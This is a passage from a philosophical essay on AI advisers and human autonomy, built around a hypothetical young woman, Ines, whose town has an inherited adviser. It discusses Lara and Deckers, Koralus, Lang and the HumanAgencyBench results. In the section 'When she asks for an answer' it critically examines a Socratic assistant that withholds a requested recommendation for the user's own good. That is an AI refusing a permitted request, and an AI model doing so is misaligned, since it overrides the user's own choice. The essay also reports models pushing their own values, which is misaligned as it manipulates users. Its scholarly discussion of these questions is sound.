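A more serious difficulty is that an assistant's questions can reflect values. Lara and Deckers want an assistant with no built-in ethical perspective, but Lang doubts this is possible, because something has to determine which questions it asks. Lara and Deckers' own design supports his doubt. Their assistant would press the user for an ultimate criterion that makes all her judgements coherent, yet they argue in the same paper that a person can reject consistency as a value without making a logical error. If value pluralists are right that good reasons can conflict, pressing Ines for a single criterion could make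 her give up a good reason just for the sake of consistency.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, also wants AI to ask questions, but he starts from the danger of giving people too little help. He argues that as life becomes more complicated, people without AI will face more choices than they can handle and lose "agency", by which he means the ability to act effectively. But if AI frames their options for them, they will act effectively on priorities that are not their own, and so lose autonomy.

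He thinks a good philosophy tutor shows how to avoid both. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject and helps her through them without trying to convert her. A new student may not be able to tell what the tutor believes.

The aim is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person would keep her judgement whichever of an appropriate range of questions she went on to consider. She doesn't have to consider them all. Someone who has stocked her fridge with care can eat whatever she finds there, because she would probably choose much the same after long thought. This partly defends variant B, in which Ines submits the form unread, since accepting a suggestion about rubbish collection may be like eating from that fridge. But her judgement was not in equilibrium if she would drop nursing as soon as someone asked whether she would have written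 it in an empty box.

He concedes that questions can also steer people. A food delivery app might ask a hungry customer whether she has seen what is most popular in her area today, and so lead her away from the fish she would have picked on reflection. He answers that the questioner must itself be seeking the truth, and that communities of inquirers gradually learn which questions matter. But in Ines's town, that community grew up with the adviser, so it may never occur to anyone there to ask why young people should live near their parents.

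### Reasoning with the user

Lang proposes an adviser that combines the user's personal values with argument. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to being that person. It can disagree with her, but it has to explain why and cannot overrule her, an approach Lang calls "co-reasoning".

He contrasts it with advisers committed to a fixed creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, which would always defend the same doctrine. If a user's views changed, such an adviser could only try to win her back. An inherited adviser with fixed principles is similar, except that its user didn't choose it. People would probably not pick a Calvinist adviser unless they already leaned towards Calvinism, but Ines had her adviser before she had any creed.

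A personal adviser has to cope with the fact that people change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now professes. Suppose Ines told it at 16 that she wanted to be a musician above all. At 24, after a winter of failed auditions, she writes that she would rather be a nurse. There are three possible explanations:

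1. the adviser misunderstood her at 16;
2. she has really changed;
3. she still cares about music, but denies it because failing hurts.

An adviser that held a user to her old values would treat a real change in them as weakness. One that always followed her latest wishes would help an aspiring musician abandon music because of one bad winter. Lang thinks conversation can often show whether her values have changed. If she says she "never" wanted to be a musician, the adviser probably misunderstood her, while "no longer" suggests a change. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests that she still holds the old value, while feeling distant from it suggests that she doesn't.

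By default, he would have the adviser support the view the user has endorsed after deliberation, but not always. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong, and an adviser that supported Huck's considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

When the evidence is unclear, Lang wants the adviser to leave its models as they are until it learns more. This favours the older values, because the adviser would go on treating Ines as a musician while it waited. The adviser would be fairer to her if it said it was unsure and showed what it would recommend under each reading of the evidence.

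With an inherited adviser, a person's starting values may come from the builders. Suppose Ines had said at 16 that she wanted a secure job near home, and discovered music only at 24. Dropping anchor, meant as loyalty to her younger self, would then preserve the builders' influence. Co-reasoning is a better answer to step 3 if she has had other sources of values, though the builders still set the standards for the argument.

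Lang also worries that people give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user might accept a false description of herself and come to fit it. When users have no strong preference, he would have the adviser influence them as little as possible. He leaves open how the method could work for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion. These would include Ines in variant C, where she cannot decide without the adviser.

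### Changing the town

Whatever kind of adviser the town has, it could change the conditions in which people take advice.

The design could allow rival advisers, as in the marketplace of AI agents that Koralus recommends. This bears on step 3, because the rivals would have different builders, and on step 2, because somebody has to decide when they disagree. Suppose Ines is right on 70% of questions with two options, two advisers are each right on 90%, and all three make errors independently. Out of 100 questions, the advisers agree on 82 and are right on 81 of those. If Ines decides the other 18 herself, she gets about 13 right. Her total is about 94, compared with 90 for following either adviser alone.

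A user who consults two advisers gains nothing if both make the same mistakes. Lara and Deckers also point out that if people hand their moral decisions to machines built on different theories, they give up the chance of ever agreeing. A milder version of this could happen in a town where each family picked an adviser that already shared its views.

The town could also address step 2 by no longer filling in the boxes. Koralus accepts that people do not have enough attention to choose actively about everything, so the town might leave the boxes for work and marriage empty and keep suggestions on minor forms. But he would also ask how defaults affect people's ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension that required almost no decisions from them. Relying on it was sensible, but it probably left them less prepared when pensions changed and they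 had to plan for themselves.

Unaided practice also addresses step 2, and is the only one of these devices aimed directly at variant C. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors who use AI, and the town could adopt it by giving no advice on every fifth form. This would probably protect Ines's skill more than it reduced her reliance. In Oberman's equation, reliance settles at 50% if cultivation and decay are both 0.01, and removing cultivation from every fifth round lowers that only to about 44%. Practice would also lead to more mistakes, since on the figures above Ines makes 20 more in every 100 decisions without advice.

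A less demanding rule would have Ines write down her own answer before the adviser showed its suggestion. She could still accept the suggestion, so she need not lose any accuracy. Rosa has deferred to her adviser for ten years and has no recent decisions of her own to compare with its suggestions. This rule would give her a new record of them every year. However, people who know that the adviser will give them an answer may write down their own without much thought.

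People can improve their skills by studying what machines do. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players played better after observing how AI programs played. But a Go player finds out within hours whether a new idea works, while Ines may need fifteen years to find out.

Finally, the town could require each generation to readopt or amend the adviser's principles, which would otherwise lapse. This requirement bears on step 3, and Koralus gives a reason for it that doesn't depend on the rights of the living. He suggests that people in a civilisation with only inherited textbooks and instructors to teach them might doubt that the books contained knowledge rather than the word of ancient authorities who happened to be right. He thinks knowledge stays reliable because people keep testing it. Lara and Deckers make a similar point about morality. If people in the nineteenth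 century had fixed a machine's values and let it make their decisions, those decisions would have continued to reflect the views about slavery and women that were widespread at the time.

Koralus warns that very broad use of AI in decisions could shape the criteria people judge by, including when they judge whether to keep using it. If that happened, a town's vote on renewing its adviser would do little good. The town could at least stop the adviser from giving advice about its own renewal, and invite people who had lived elsewhere to argue against renewing it.

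Even a fair vote gives control to the living generation as a whole, not to Ines individually. If she loses, the adviser will still apply principles she rejects, but her living neighbours will have chosen them, and she can argue with those neighbours before the next vote. In variant D, nobody can amend the adviser, so the town would have to build a new one before such a vote was possible.

### How present chatbots score

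Companies can publish rules for how their chatbots should treat people, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, but only tests can show how the chatbots behave. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures six behaviours that affect people's control over their own decisions. Language models write and check the simulated users' requests, AI assistants answer them, and a language model evaluates the answers.

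Support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation. Models that were more capable or had more training in following instructions did not consistently do better.

The result for Anthropic shows why an overall score can mislead. An assistant could do well on most of the six behaviours and still push its own values on Ines, which matters most for step 3. But the benchmark involved no real users, so it cannot show that anyone's values changed or that anyone became better at deciding. It also tested models available in 2025, and companies have released many newer ones since.

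Anyone who designs such a test must also decide how much help is good for people. If Ines asks for a one-word answer and gets one, a marker who values reflection may still score the reply badly.

### When she asks for an answer

Suppose the town adopts a Socratic assistant. On the last evening for registration, Ines tells it that she is tired of thinking and wants it to tell her whether to choose nursing or music. The assistant has worked out a recommendation, but it asks her which choice she would regret more. Withholding the recommendation for her own good and against her wishes is paternalism, even though the good in question is her autonomy.

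Lara and Deckers deny that their assistant would threaten autonomy, since it would make people better at reasoning. But it could improve a person's reasoning without her consent. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that other proposals for moral enhancement fail because they disregard personal autonomy. By that standard, his own assistant should stop asking questions when a user refuses them.

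An adviser can sometimes refuse to answer without being paternalist. If Queloz is right that only Ines can settle what matters most to her, the adviser should say it can't answer that question, though it can still tell her which option best fits what she has said about herself. A company that sells only a tool for thinking doesn't override anyone, just as a publisher doesn't by printing a textbook without solutions, as long as people can get answers somewhere else. Ines can't, which is another reason for the town to allow rival advisers.

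The adviser could also do both. Rahij can say that it is raining and point to the window. The form could show Ines the best reasons for and against nursing, with the recommendation one click away. If her father has chest pains and she asks whether to call an ambulance, it should tell her to call. She may still click straight through to every recommendation and end up in variant B again, because no design can guarantee that she thinks about a choice while also letting her decide whether to think about it.

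Her prior consent may not settle this. Suppose that at 20 Ines had told the adviser never to give her a verdict on a major personal decision, even if she begged for one. If it refused her at 24, it would be acting on her earlier judgement, like a friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at her request. But she is also using her own judgement when she asks for a verdict at 24.

Relying on her consent brings back the Anchoring Problem, because the adviser has to choose between her earlier and later wishes. She may never have meant the rule to apply on the night of a deadline, or she may have changed her mind about how she wants to make decisions. But this may also be the kind of weak moment she meant the rule for.

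A delay would handle this better than a refusal. If Ines could cancel the rule at any time, but the change took effect a day later, a weak moment would usually pass before then, and she would lose only a day if she had really changed her mind. The adviser would have to remind her of the rule well before any deadline, or the delay would amount to a refusal.

How much her consent counts also depends on what she agreed to. Lang points out that people can hardly give informed consent to a personalised adviser when nobody can reliably predict how it will behave or affect them. At 20, Ines could understand "no verdicts on big decisions" much better than "help me become who I want to be", so her consent to the first carries more weight. Drawing on Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, Lang also holds that people cannot coherently use personalisation to submit to an adviser that disregards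 their own perspective. An unbreakable rule against verdicts would be less drastic, because it would leave the decisions with Ines, but she would still be bound at 24 by a choice she made at 20.

Rosa consented to the opposite when she resolved to follow the adviser in everything. Withholding answers from her would override a judgement she took a whole winter to reach, which is harder to defend than refusing Ines when she is tired. If consent can justify refusing Ines, it can also justify answering Rosa, so a design that relies on consent cannot prevent users from willingly deferring to the adviser.

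Asking for consent helps least in variant C, because Ines would have to consult the adviser to decide whether she wanted it to stop giving her answers. If the answers stopped without warning, the form on her desk would go unfinished. The town could instead offer her practice in making decisions, starting with small ones, and let her stop whenever she liked.

Holding back answers would have been easier to justify when Ines was a child. Few people think a teacher wrongs a seven-year-old by making her do sums without a calculator. An adult could complain that her judgement was being overridden, but a child is still developing that judgement. If the adviser had held back some answers while Ines was growing up, she might have reached 18 able to decide for herself how much advice she wanted.
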